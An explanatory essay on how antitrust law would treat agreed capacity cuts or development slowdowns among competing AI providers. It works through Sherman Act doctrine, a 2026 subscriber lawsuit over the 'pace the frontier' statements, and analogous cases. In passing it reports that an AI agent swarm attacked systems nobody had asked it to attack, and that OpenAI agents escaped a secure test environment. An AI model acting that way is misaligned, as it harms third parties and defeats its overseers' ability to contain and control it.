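# Antitrust law and agreed capacity cuts among competing AI providers

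## Why antitrust law treats an agreed cut in output as a cartel

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids businesses to agree with their rivals not to compete. Its oldest target is the cartel, a group of sellers who push up prices by agreeing to fix the price or to sell less. Companies that run large AI models and sell access to them may one day want to sell less for reasons unrelated to profit. For example, a power grid might be close to collapse with data centers among its largest loads, or attackers might be using several companies' models at once to break into hospital networks. In either case, providers could reduce the danger with a throttle, a temporary cut in the amount of AI service a provider runs for customers, short of switching it off. This would work best if every large provider took part. But a joint throttle has the form of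 an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to produce, sell or develop less than each would alone, and American courts put output restrictions in the same class as price fixing.

The providers would want an agreement because a provider that throttled alone would lose customers. A software company that runs into one provider's limits can send the same requests to another, so the total load hardly falls. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the same problem for a pause in developing new models. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory stopped, in Felstead's view because none could be confident that the others would follow. A throttle is shorter than a pause and affects service rather than research, but each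 company has the same reason to wait for the others.

### What counts as an agreement

The central American rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade between the states or with foreign countries. It applies only where two or more parties have agreed, so a provider that decides by itself to serve fewer requests does not violate it, even if prices rise. The European Union's counterpart, Article 101 of its founding treaty, expressly covers agreements to limit production.

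The agreement need not be in writing. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors defines an agreement as an understanding or meeting of minds between at least two competitors (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The agreement is itself the offense, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone carried it out. A rule that members of an association adopt for themselves is enough, and so is a plan that runs through a go-between. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, named all eight as addressees on every letter, and asked each for the same terms. Although there was no proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the plan depended on the others and went along with it.

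That old case matters for a common proposal in AI safety. Each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, promising to stop work when the auditor reports that any laboratory's model has failed a test. Felstead thinks this design is easier to defend than a direct pact, but warns that it may still work as a joint restraint, because one laboratory's failed test cuts another's output. A throttle triggered by a shared cloud supplier or trade body would raise the same question.

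Rivals also act alike without agreeing to. Two petrol stations at one crossroads match each other's prices because each can read the other's sign. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is not in itself illegal. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers' complaint against regional telephone companies could not proceed on parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy. So if one provider announces that it is cutting usage limits by 30% because the grid operator has warned of blackouts, and three others read the announcement and do the same that day, none of them has violated section 1, provided each decided independently.

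It is harder to prove whether the firms agreed or acted independently. Judges look for circumstances that make independent action unlikely, and a common one is conduct that would hurt each firm unless its rivals did the same. A throttle fits that description rather well, which is why the providers would want an agreement. But a public emergency gives every provider the same reason to act in the same hour, an innocent explanation that most suspected cartels lack. The outcome would probably depend on what the companies had said to each other beforehand. According to Felstead, firm commitments, notice to the others, verification and consequences for defectors make a pause dependable, but each is also evidence that an agreement exists and of what its terms are.

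### Per se rule, rule of reason and ancillary restraints

Once there is an agreement, a court must decide whether it restrains trade unreasonably. Judges added the word "unreasonably", which is not in section 1, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw all of private contract law, as the Supreme Court explained in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

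Under the per se rule, courts treat some types of agreement as illegal without examining their effects or the reasons for them, because judges have learned from experience that such agreements nearly always harm competition. The usual examples are price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output. Other agreements generally come under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, often by proving that the defendants have market power, meaning the ability to hold prices above the competitive level. The defendants then show how the restraint helps competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a milder measure would have worked as well. Courts use an intermediate "quick look" when anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics could see that the arrangement would hurt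 customers.

Whether a court applies the per se rule often decides the case. Under that rule, grid engineers could testify that the AI providers' agreed cut had averted a blackout, and their testimony would have no bearing on liability.

Defendants can keep a restraint out of the per se class by showing that it is "ancillary", meaning subordinate to a lawful joint project and reasonably necessary to it. The idea is older than the Sherman Act. In *Mitchel v. Reynolds* (1711), an English court enforced a baker's promise not to compete with the man who had taken over his bakery. The promise covered a limited time and only the area in which the bakery had traded, and without such promises few people would pay much for a going business. The Court in *Professional Engineers* treated *Mitchel* as the origin of the rule of reason. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the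 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), used a similar test in guidelines from 2000, which Felstead quotes. Competitors who combined their operations in a way that raised efficiency got the rule of reason for any restriction "reasonably related" to the combination and "reasonably necessary" to its benefits. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, but the ancillary doctrine still applies because it comes from the courts.

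If two providers build a data center together, they may cap how much of it each can use at peak hours to keep the cooling from failing. That cap is ancillary to a joint project that either provider might not have built alone. If four providers, each with its own data centers and customers, instead agree to serve 30% fewer requests for two days, the restriction serves no joint product. Lawyers call such a restraint "naked", even when the motive for it is good.

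### What a 30% cut does to prices and revenue

Antitrust law is suspicious of output agreements because cutting output raises the price. Suppose demand has a constant elasticity ε, so that each 1% rise in price reduces the quantity customers buy by about ε%. Quantity is then Q = A × P^(−ε), where P is the price and A is a constant for the size of the market. If total output falls to 70% of its former level, the price at which demand again equals supply rises by a factor of 0.7^(−1/ε), and sellers' revenue changes by a factor of 0.7^(1−1/ε).

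The table below uses invented elasticities for illustration, so its figures are not estimates for any real AI service. The last column shows the case where four providers of equal size sell the same product, and one cuts output by 30% while the other three hold theirs steady.

| Elasticity of demand | Price if all cut 30% | Industry revenue if all cut 30% | Revenue of one provider that cuts alone |
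|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +104% | +43% | −18% |
| 1.0 | +43% | no change | −24% |
| 1.5 | +27% | −11% | −26% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a joint 30% cut in output about doubles the price and raises the sellers' revenue by 43%. A provider that made the same cut alone would lose 18% of its revenue, or the full 30% if its rivals had spare machines and took over its customers at the old price. This difference between cutting together and cutting alone makes cartels attractive, and it also keeps a conscientious provider from throttling first.

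At a demand elasticity of 1.5, the price rises 27% and revenue falls 11%, but the cut may still raise profit. If the cost of serving customers falls in line with output, profit rises whenever that cost was more than about 37% of revenue before the cut. Over two days, much of the cost (chips, buildings, long leases) doesn't fall, so a short throttle is more likely to lose money than a long one. The row closest to the truth would vary by customer. A hospital that has built a model into its paperwork cannot replace it quickly, whereas a student with an essay can wait.

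The providers could answer the suspicion by freezing their prices. Where they charge by the unit of computing, revenue then falls by the full 30% whatever the elasticity of demand, and nobody profits from the shortage. But customers still want as much computing as before, so the providers would have to ration it through queues, usage caps, or a list of priority users. Under a monthly subscription, however, a frozen fee hides a price rise, because a subscriber who pays the same fee for 70% of the service pays 43% more per unit.

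A price freeze changes less legally than economically. It is good evidence of motive and reduces the damages that customers could prove, but the output restriction remains. If the providers agree with one another on the freeze, they also add an agreement on price. American courts do not consider whether an agreed price is fair, and in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. It is safer for each provider to announce its own freeze without consulting the others.

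### An output cap before the Supreme Court

The leading modern decision on output limits, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), concerned college football on television. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which had some 850 colleges and other voting members, capped the number of games that could be televised from 1982 to 1985. Two networks received 14 broadcast slots each. No college could appear more than six times in two years, and none could sell television rights outside the plan. When a group of the larger football colleges negotiated a more generous contract with a third network, the NCAA threatened any member that honored it with penalties in other sports as well as football. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued, and the trial judge found that the NCAA's controls were those of a "classic cartel".

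The Supreme Court agreed with the universities by seven votes to two, though it did not apply the per se rule. The Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits under that rule, but that a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things, such as the size of the field and who may play. It therefore let the NCAA try to justify the cap, but the NCAA failed. When the NCAA argued that it lacked market power, the Court replied that a naked limit on price or output needs a competitive justification even without proof of market power, and found that the NCAA had market power in any case. The NCAA argued that the plan protected ticket sales at games not on television, but the Court answered that this meant shielding one product from competition with another. The NCAA also claimed that the plan preserved a balance between strong and weak teams. The strongest point against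 this claim was the factual finding that stations would have shown many more games without the plan.

AI providers would start from a weaker position than the colleges did. Each can sell its service without any agreement with the others, so the reason for sparing the NCAA the per se rule does not apply. Felstead suggests that courts may also hold back from the per se rule where they have little experience with an arrangement. He cites *NCAA* for this, but the Court expressly denied that inexperience was its reason. *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), on joint licenses for music, supports the idea better, and an emergency throttle of AI service would certainly be new to any judge.

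If providers did get as far as the rule of reason, the finding in *NCAA* about the number of televised games suggests they should argue that their throttle increased total output. A throttle that keeps a grid from collapsing might leave customers with more AI service over the week than they would have had if the power had gone out, and a court applying *NCAA* can accept that kind of argument. The outcome would depend on evidence of how likely the collapse was and whether each provider could have averted it separately, by bidding for power or obeying the grid operator. Providers could not make this argument for a throttle against attackers, because its purpose is to make the models do less.

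### Safety as a justification

Providers in that position would have to defend the throttle on grounds of safety, a defense the Supreme Court rejected in *Professional Engineers*. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which had 69,000 members, had a code of ethics that forbade them to give clients prices they could compare before choosing an engineer. After the government sued in 1972, the Society admitted the essential facts but argued that price competition would endanger the public by leading to cheap, careless designs. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. It called the defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, in safety as well as price, and that courts may not reopen the question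 for one industry. It added that many products, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts, can kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

A two-day throttle differs from a standing ban on competitive bids most obviously in its short duration, but that helps less than one might expect. The baker's promise in *Mitchel* was lawful partly because it was brief, but it was also attached to the sale of a bakery. Nothing in the 1978 opinion implies that a naked restraint becomes lawful by being short. Proof that the danger is real does not obviously help either, because the Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes has bad results and still refused to inquire. It also does not matter that the victims would be strangers to the transaction, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge are mostly strangers to the contract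 for it.

A better distinction is that the providers would be making a different argument. The engineers argued that competition itself was harmful, and their rule could serve its purpose only by keeping fees up. Providers who throttle against an attack need not argue against competition. They would claim that too much use of these models is dangerous at that time, whoever sells it and at whatever price. A sympathetic judge could find that difference important, but a less sympathetic one would observe that section 1 protects output, and that a throttle reduces output by design rather than as a side effect. That objection is so close to the words of *NCAA* that providers can't rely on a judge accepting the distinction.

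A footnote in *Professional Engineers* leaves limited room for safety restrictions. Courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to a product's safety, so long as they had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability. The Court's example, *Tripoli v. Wella* (1970), involved one manufacturer's limits on how its own distributors could resell hair products, which is very different from an agreement among rivals. Even so, providers who jointly refused one hazardous type of request would come closer to fitting the footnote than providers who cut all service by 30%.

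Specialists disagree about how much room the law leaves for safety justifications. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by a failed safety test, because the risks are catastrophic and widespread, but doubts that judges would accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. One wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out any weighing of safety against competitive harm, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it anyway. Another thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, but noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Supreme Court has not softened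 its position since *Professional Engineers* in 1978. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), it again refused to relax the Sherman Act for defendants who claimed a social purpose beyond competition, and told them to take the argument to Congress. It had given the engineers the same advice, citing industries that had done so successfully, including farm cooperatives and insurers.

### Who can sue, and for how much

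Violating section 1 of the Sherman Act is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison for an individual. A separate federal statute permits a higher fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it generally reserves criminal charges for deliberate, secret cartels. It would be unlikely to charge executives who announced a throttle at a press conference with the energy secretary. The department can also ask a court to stop the conduct, and the FTC can seek to stop it through its own procedures, but a two-day throttle would probably be over before a judge ruled.

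Private suits are the larger worry. A customer who proves injury recovers three times the proven loss (treble damages), plus lawyers' fees. Each member of the conspiracy is liable for all the harm the group caused, and has no right under federal law to make the others contribute. Suppose customers normally spend $1 billion on AI services over the period of a throttle that cuts output by 30%. With prices free to move and an elasticity of 0.5, they would pay about $1.43 billion for service that would have cost $700 million at the old price. The overcharge is about $730 million, and three times that is nearly $2.2 billion.

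With subscription fees frozen, customers could still claim they had paid $1 billion for 70% of what they had bought, a loss of $300 million before trebling. Courts might not accept so simple a measure, but consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* already allege reduced subscription value as their injury, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

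State attorneys general can bring federal claims on behalf of their residents, also for treble damages, and can enforce their own states' antitrust laws. As Felstead points out, federal decisions not to prosecute do not bind them. Even if federal enforcers signaled that they would not prosecute, any of the fifty states and any customer could therefore still sue a provider. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to deter companies even from cooperation they might successfully defend.

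### The risk in sharing capacity data

To throttle together, providers need information about each other that competitors normally keep secret. Each must disclose its usual load to set the baseline for a 30% cut, and its current load to show that it is complying. To make the cuts where they do the least harm, someone must also know which providers have spare machines and which customers are using the rest.

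Such an exchange can violate section 1 even if the throttle never happens. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an exchange of price information among box makers who had not agreed on what to charge. It clarified in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not illegal per se, and that the result depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Both factors add to the legal risk for AI providers, because the leading providers are few and utilization, the share of its machines that a provider has in use, is commercially revealing. A company that knows its rivals are running at 95% of capacity knows that they cannot take its customers, so it can raise prices with little fear. If it sees them running at 60%, it has reason to expect a price war, or to propose avoiding one. This information remains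 useful after the emergency ends. Felstead names projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of data that could soften rivalry without any formal agreement, and figures on spare capacity could have the same effect.

The usual precaution is to send the figures to an independent third party, who publishes only old or combined numbers. For many years, companies in many industries modeled their exchanges on a safe harbor that the FTC and the Justice Department wrote for health care in 1996. It required data more than three months old from at least five contributors, none supplying more than a quarter of any published figure. An AI throttle could hardly have met those conditions, since three-month-old data is useless for managing a blackout and a market with four large providers has too few contributors. The agencies withdrew the safe harbor in 2023. They have since asked for public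 comment on new guidance, suggesting information sharing as one topic, and were still working on it in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In the meantime, providers can reduce the risk by having a grid operator or an independent engineer collect each company's load in confidence, calculate each company's cut separately, and tell the others only whether everyone has complied. This would keep the raw figures from rivals' sales departments and so address the exchange of information, but the agreement to cut output would still need its own legal justification.

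## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the lawsuit against it

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies that sell them for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is not about how much service the companies sell, but it matters to providers planning a joint capacity cut because it tests how much rival executives can say to one another before a court finds an agreement.

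### From the employees' letter to the complaint

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs later cited that phrase as a sign that coordination had already begun, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

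Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the call on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were helping to build their own successors, and this had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines.

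Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei saw the antitrust problem in the second step, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the US government to mediate or at least enable talks between the laboratories by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

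His rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea, and added "we will do the same" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that day. On September 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of consistent safety requirements, but saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting "the work of providing this confidence". The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

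Three days later, on September 18, the subscribers sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paying subscriber to those services in the country. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

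The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say the essay made the offer, the replies accepted it, and Lehane confirmed it. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. Its facts come from executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs also treat the request for a waiver as evidence. They argue that Amodei asked for one because he understood that he was proposing coordination between competitors, and that the companies showed intent by going ahead without it.

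The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of AI companies agreeing on restraint among themselves, not to AI safety work in general. They do not allege that the safety fears are fake. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

### Whether the replies amounted to an agreement

To win under section 1, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement that unreasonably restrains interstate commerce. As private parties, they must also prove that the agreement injured them. Nobody is likely to dispute that AI subscriptions are interstate commerce, but each of the other points is open to serious argument.

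The plaintiffs' best precedent for proving an agreement is *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case. A cinema operator had written to eight film distributors, asking them to stop cheaper cinemas from later showing its first-run films for less than 25 cents or in a double bill. The distributors then imposed those terms. The Court found it enough that the distributors knew all eight had been invited and "gave their adherence to the scheme and participated in it".

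Amodei's essay resembles that letter in several ways. Every rival could read it and knew that the others were reading it too. Amodei also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes joint restraint attractive to competitors. The employees' remark about competitive pressure helps explain why each company would want assurance from the others before slowing down.

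But the film distributors knew exactly which terms they were accepting. Amodei's summary of his second step gives no number or date for the limits on progress, and Altman and Musk did not suggest any in their replies. Musk promised nothing, and the only specific promise in Altman's first post was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't reduce anyone's output and which Anthropic had already promised to do on its own.

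Altman's second statement is less damaging in full than in paraphrase. He proposed to start "the work of providing this confidence", which in context seems to mean showing that AI companies meet consistent safety requirements, though the plaintiffs can say that OpenAI refused to wait for an exemption. Lehane's remark is similarly ambiguous, because companies can work together on safety for several weeks by comparing test methods or reporting attacks to one another, without discussing how fast anyone will train the next model. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

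The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that the private talks were about the pace of AI development. According to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they allege that a working group had existed since July. ChatGPT wrote that commentary, so it is weak evidence of what the complaint contains. Even by its account, SpaceXAI is less connected to the private talks than the other three defendants, and its lawyers could argue that Musk merely agreed with an essay.

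Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the AI subscribers' complaint survives a motion to dismiss if the facts it alleges, taken as true, make an agreement plausible, even if the judge does not think it probable. The telephone customers in *Twombly* failed partly because they identified no particular time, place or person in the alleged conspiracy. The AI subscribers can name the participants and dates of a public exchange, and they have a statement that private talks took place.

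*Twombly* also helps the AI companies, because the customers in that case had relied on an executive's public remark as a hint of a pact. The head of the telephone company Qwest had told a newspaper that entering a neighboring company's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could read the whole article, in which the executive had also given a business reason for staying out. Anthropic can likewise ask the judge to read all of Amodei's essay, including the passage about needing government support.

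Speaking in public does not by itself protect the companies. In 1990 the federal appeals court for the western states, whose decisions bind the *Buist* court, held that oil companies' public price announcements could help prove a conspiracy. *In re Domestic Airline Travel* is a closer parallel. Passengers accused four airlines of limiting the number of seats they flew, citing investor calls in which airline executives had praised "capacity discipline", and in 2016 a judge in Washington let the claims go forward. But those passengers could also point to several years of changes in the airlines' capacity, while the AI subscribers filed suit six days after the essay.

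If the rivals did not accept Amodei's proposal, it cannot violate section 1. The FTC has sometimes challenged unaccepted invitations under its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it reached a settlement with Valassis, one of two publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how the two could end a price war. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so it would not help the *Buist* subscribers. But a provider that announced, "We will cut service by 30% if the others do the same," would risk an FTC case.

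The public statements alone give the subscribers a plausible case that three companies agreed to talk about safety, but a much weaker case that four agreed to slow down. A judge could reasonably dismiss the complaint or let it proceed. If it proceeds, the companies will have to hand over messages, meeting notes and release plans, which would show much more clearly than social media posts whether they had agreed on a pace. A defendant that waives formal service normally has 60 days to respond to a complaint, and judges often take months to decide a motion to dismiss. A case filed in mid-September would therefore not ordinarily have produced a ruling on these points by early December.

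### How far the right to petition protects the companies

Some of the statements asked the government to act, and the Sherman Act does not reach such requests. This protection is called the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had run a joint publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, their competitors. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid businesses from seeking a law together, even if their purpose is to restrain competition and their publicity is deceptive. The Court extended the rule to lobbying executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965).

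This protection clearly covers the employees' letter, which asked the government for help, as well as Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's support for a federal framework. AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration called that effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The lobbying would be lawful even if the administration were right about the motive.

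But the doctrine does not protect a private restraint merely because the companies behind it are also lobbying. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though the lawyers were trying to influence the government. The railroads in *Noerr* had asked the government to impose a restraint, whereas the lawyers imposed one themselves to put pressure on the government. AI companies may therefore lobby together for a law that slows them all down, but they may not agree among themselves to slow down before Congress passes it.

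A private safety code is also outside the protection, even if governments are likely to adopt it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit feared competition from plastic. A private association writes the model electrical code, and the steel makers packed one of its meetings with new members, who voted down plastic conduit. Many states routinely turn that code into law, but the Court refused to treat the association as a legislature. The second step in Amodei's plan faces the same difficulty if the companies set the limits first and hope governments will endorse them later.

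The plaintiffs may still be able to use protected statements as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Court said that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying when it helps to show the purpose and character of other conduct. So the request for a waiver could be used at trial even if the request itself was legal. It would be poor proof of guilt, because a company that asks whether it may coordinate shows that it knows the law, and many careful companies ask before they act. If judges treated every such request as proof of guilt, companies would stop asking.

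### What the subscribers have lost

The Clayton Act lets people sue for damages when an antitrust violation injures them in their "business or property". The Supreme Court held in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that a consumer who overpays meets that requirement. The *Buist* plaintiffs claim that the products they pay for will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of what they buy. They do not claim that subscription prices went up.

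In principle this can be real harm. Someone who pays the same monthly fee for an inferior product is worse off, and switching subscriptions doesn't help if all the leading companies slow down together. But it is hard to prove that this has happened. A subscriber could have lost something by September 18 only if at least one company had withheld an improvement it would otherwise have released. The companies had six days to do that if the agreement dates from the essay, or a little over seven weeks if it dates from the July letter.

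The plaintiffs would then have to estimate how fast the models would have improved without an agreement. A new model can be late because a training run failed, chips were scarce, or something went wrong in testing. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A company would ordinarily pause on its own for such a reason, and the effect would be hard to separate from that of a pact. The companies can also quote Amodei's assurance that "progress will still seem fast" under his plan. In a second essay on November 30, he wrote that "everything is happening faster".

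An injunction requires less proof than damages, because the Clayton Act allows a court to act against threatened loss. The plaintiffs would need to show only that an unlawful agreement made a worse product likely, not that any subscriber had already received one. A judge could order the four companies not to agree on the pace of development and leave each free to slow down independently. The injunction therefore seems a more realistic goal than damages, unless the plaintiffs can add later events to their complaint.

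### The test for an agreement about development

If there was an agreement and it threatened to harm subscribers, the court would still have to choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. The plaintiffs will call the slowdown an output restriction and ask for the per se rule. They would have to persuade the judge that improving models counts as output, even though the number of subscriptions sold might stay the same or grow.

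The US Justice Department brought a case on a similar theory in 1969, when it sued four American carmakers and their trade association for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement forbade them to hold back one another's work on pollution controls. No court decided whether the alleged agreement was illegal per se.

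European law is more explicit, since Article 101 covers agreements to limit "technical development" as well as production. The European Commission applied that wording in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. The two companies and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. In both of these cases, though, the carmakers were accused of holding back safer technology, whereas AI companies would be holding back technology they think is dangerous.

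That difference may win sympathy, but it helps the companies little under *Professional Engineers*, which bars the argument that competition itself is unsafe. They would do better to argue that they agreed on safety standards, not on speed. Courts usually judge private standards by the rule of reason, provided the body that writes them has procedures to prevent abuse by competitors. *Allied Tube* supports that approach and recognizes that good standards can make products more useful to buyers. If outside evaluation makes customers trust a model more, they may buy more of it.

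Under the rule of reason, the plaintiffs would also have to account for companies outside the alleged pact. If the four defendants slowed down while other developers did not, customers could eventually switch to those developers. Amodei also worries about being overtaken, but by authoritarian states. The four defendants might still have enough power over the American subscription market to harm customers, but the plaintiffs would need evidence of it.

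A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a shared commitment to admit evaluators, and would have a good chance of upholding it. An agreed ceiling on the rate of progress is much riskier, because each company can develop models without the others and the ceiling serves no joint product. The companies would have strong reason to show that they never agreed to a ceiling.

### Anthropic's decision to delay

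Anthropic took a different approach on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called these "voluntary and unilateral actions" and also proposed legislation that would bind the whole industry.

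If that description is accurate, section 1 does not apply. It still would not apply if OpenAI read the essay and postponed training for its own reasons, because that would be conscious parallelism.

Calling the delay "unilateral" will not settle the matter, because any member of a cartel can say the same of its own cuts. The *Buist* plaintiffs could argue that the delay was Anthropic's first performance of the September agreement and the first harm subscribers could complain of. Anthropic's best reply would be that it had not made the delay conditional on what anyone else did. In an ordinary cartel, a member cuts back because it expects the others to do so, and stops when they cheat. If Anthropic's internal records show that it chose the six weeks to finish particular security work, and would have done so even if all its rivals had kept training, they would support its claim that it decided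 independently. Messages asking what OpenAI planned to do in December would support the plaintiffs.

Delaying alone also lets rivals keep training for those six weeks, a disadvantage the July signatories had described. Anthropic has no lawful way to make rivals promise not to train during that time.

### Slower development and reduced service

An agreement to throttle service would restrict output more clearly than an agreement to slow development. A provider that serves 30% fewer requests sells less of an existing product to existing customers, and both the provider and its customers can measure the drop. In *Buist*, by contrast, the parties will have to argue about models that don't exist yet and when they would have appeared. Even a judge who doubts that slower improvement counts as reduced output would accept that a throttle does.

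In a separate case, a federal magistrate judge in California allowed customers to proceed with claims that Anthropic had misled them about how much usage the most expensive versions of Claude included, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The case concerns advertising, not antitrust, but it shows that subscribers regard usage as a quantity they have paid for.

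The injury from a usage cut is also easier to calculate. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and every provider cuts usage by 30% for two days without reducing its fee. Two days of service cost about $1.33, and 30% of that is 40 cents. If ten million subscribers could each prove that loss, treble damages would come to $12 million, not counting claims from businesses that use far more. The *Buist* plaintiffs may claim a much larger sum, because a year-long slowdown could deprive customers of much more than a two-day cut would. But they would need expert witnesses to estimate the progress lost in that year, while a subscriber whose usage was cut could prove the loss with a bill and a usage log.

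The two kinds of restraint can have opposite effects, because training and serving customers often require the same chips. Postponing training may let a company offer more service in the meantime, while throttling customers may free chips for training. A failing power grid limits the temptation to use the freed chips this way, because the machines have to use less electricity whatever they are doing. But the machines could keep running during a cyberattack, and four providers that cut off customers while using the spare chips to train their next models would have trouble persuading a jury that they had acted for the public.

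## Output limits defended on public grounds: egg producers and coal investors

Courts have ruled on two alleged output limits that the defendants justified by a public purpose. American egg producers adopted rules that gave each hen more cage space. Three large investment firms that owned shares in competing coal companies joined campaigns to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Egg buyers in the first case and state governments in the second said that these actions really reduced supply and raised prices. A judge deciding whether an AI throttle was a safety measure or a cartel would probably want the kinds of evidence used in these cases.

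### How the hen rules worked

The trade group United Egg Producers (UEP) ran an animal-welfare program whose members could sell eggs under the label "UEP Certified". As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit described the program in *In re Processed Egg Products* (2020), producers had to put fewer hens in each cage and could not "backfill", or replace caged hens that had died. They could use the label only if all of their eggs came from hens kept under these rules.

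The cage rule has an obvious animal welfare purpose, and Rose Acre Farms, one of the largest producers, offered evidence that hens with more room lay more eggs. But the rule also means that fewer hens fit in an existing henhouse. If a cage that held eight hens is limited to six, the flock shrinks by a quarter, and each remaining hen would have to lay a third more eggs to keep output the same.

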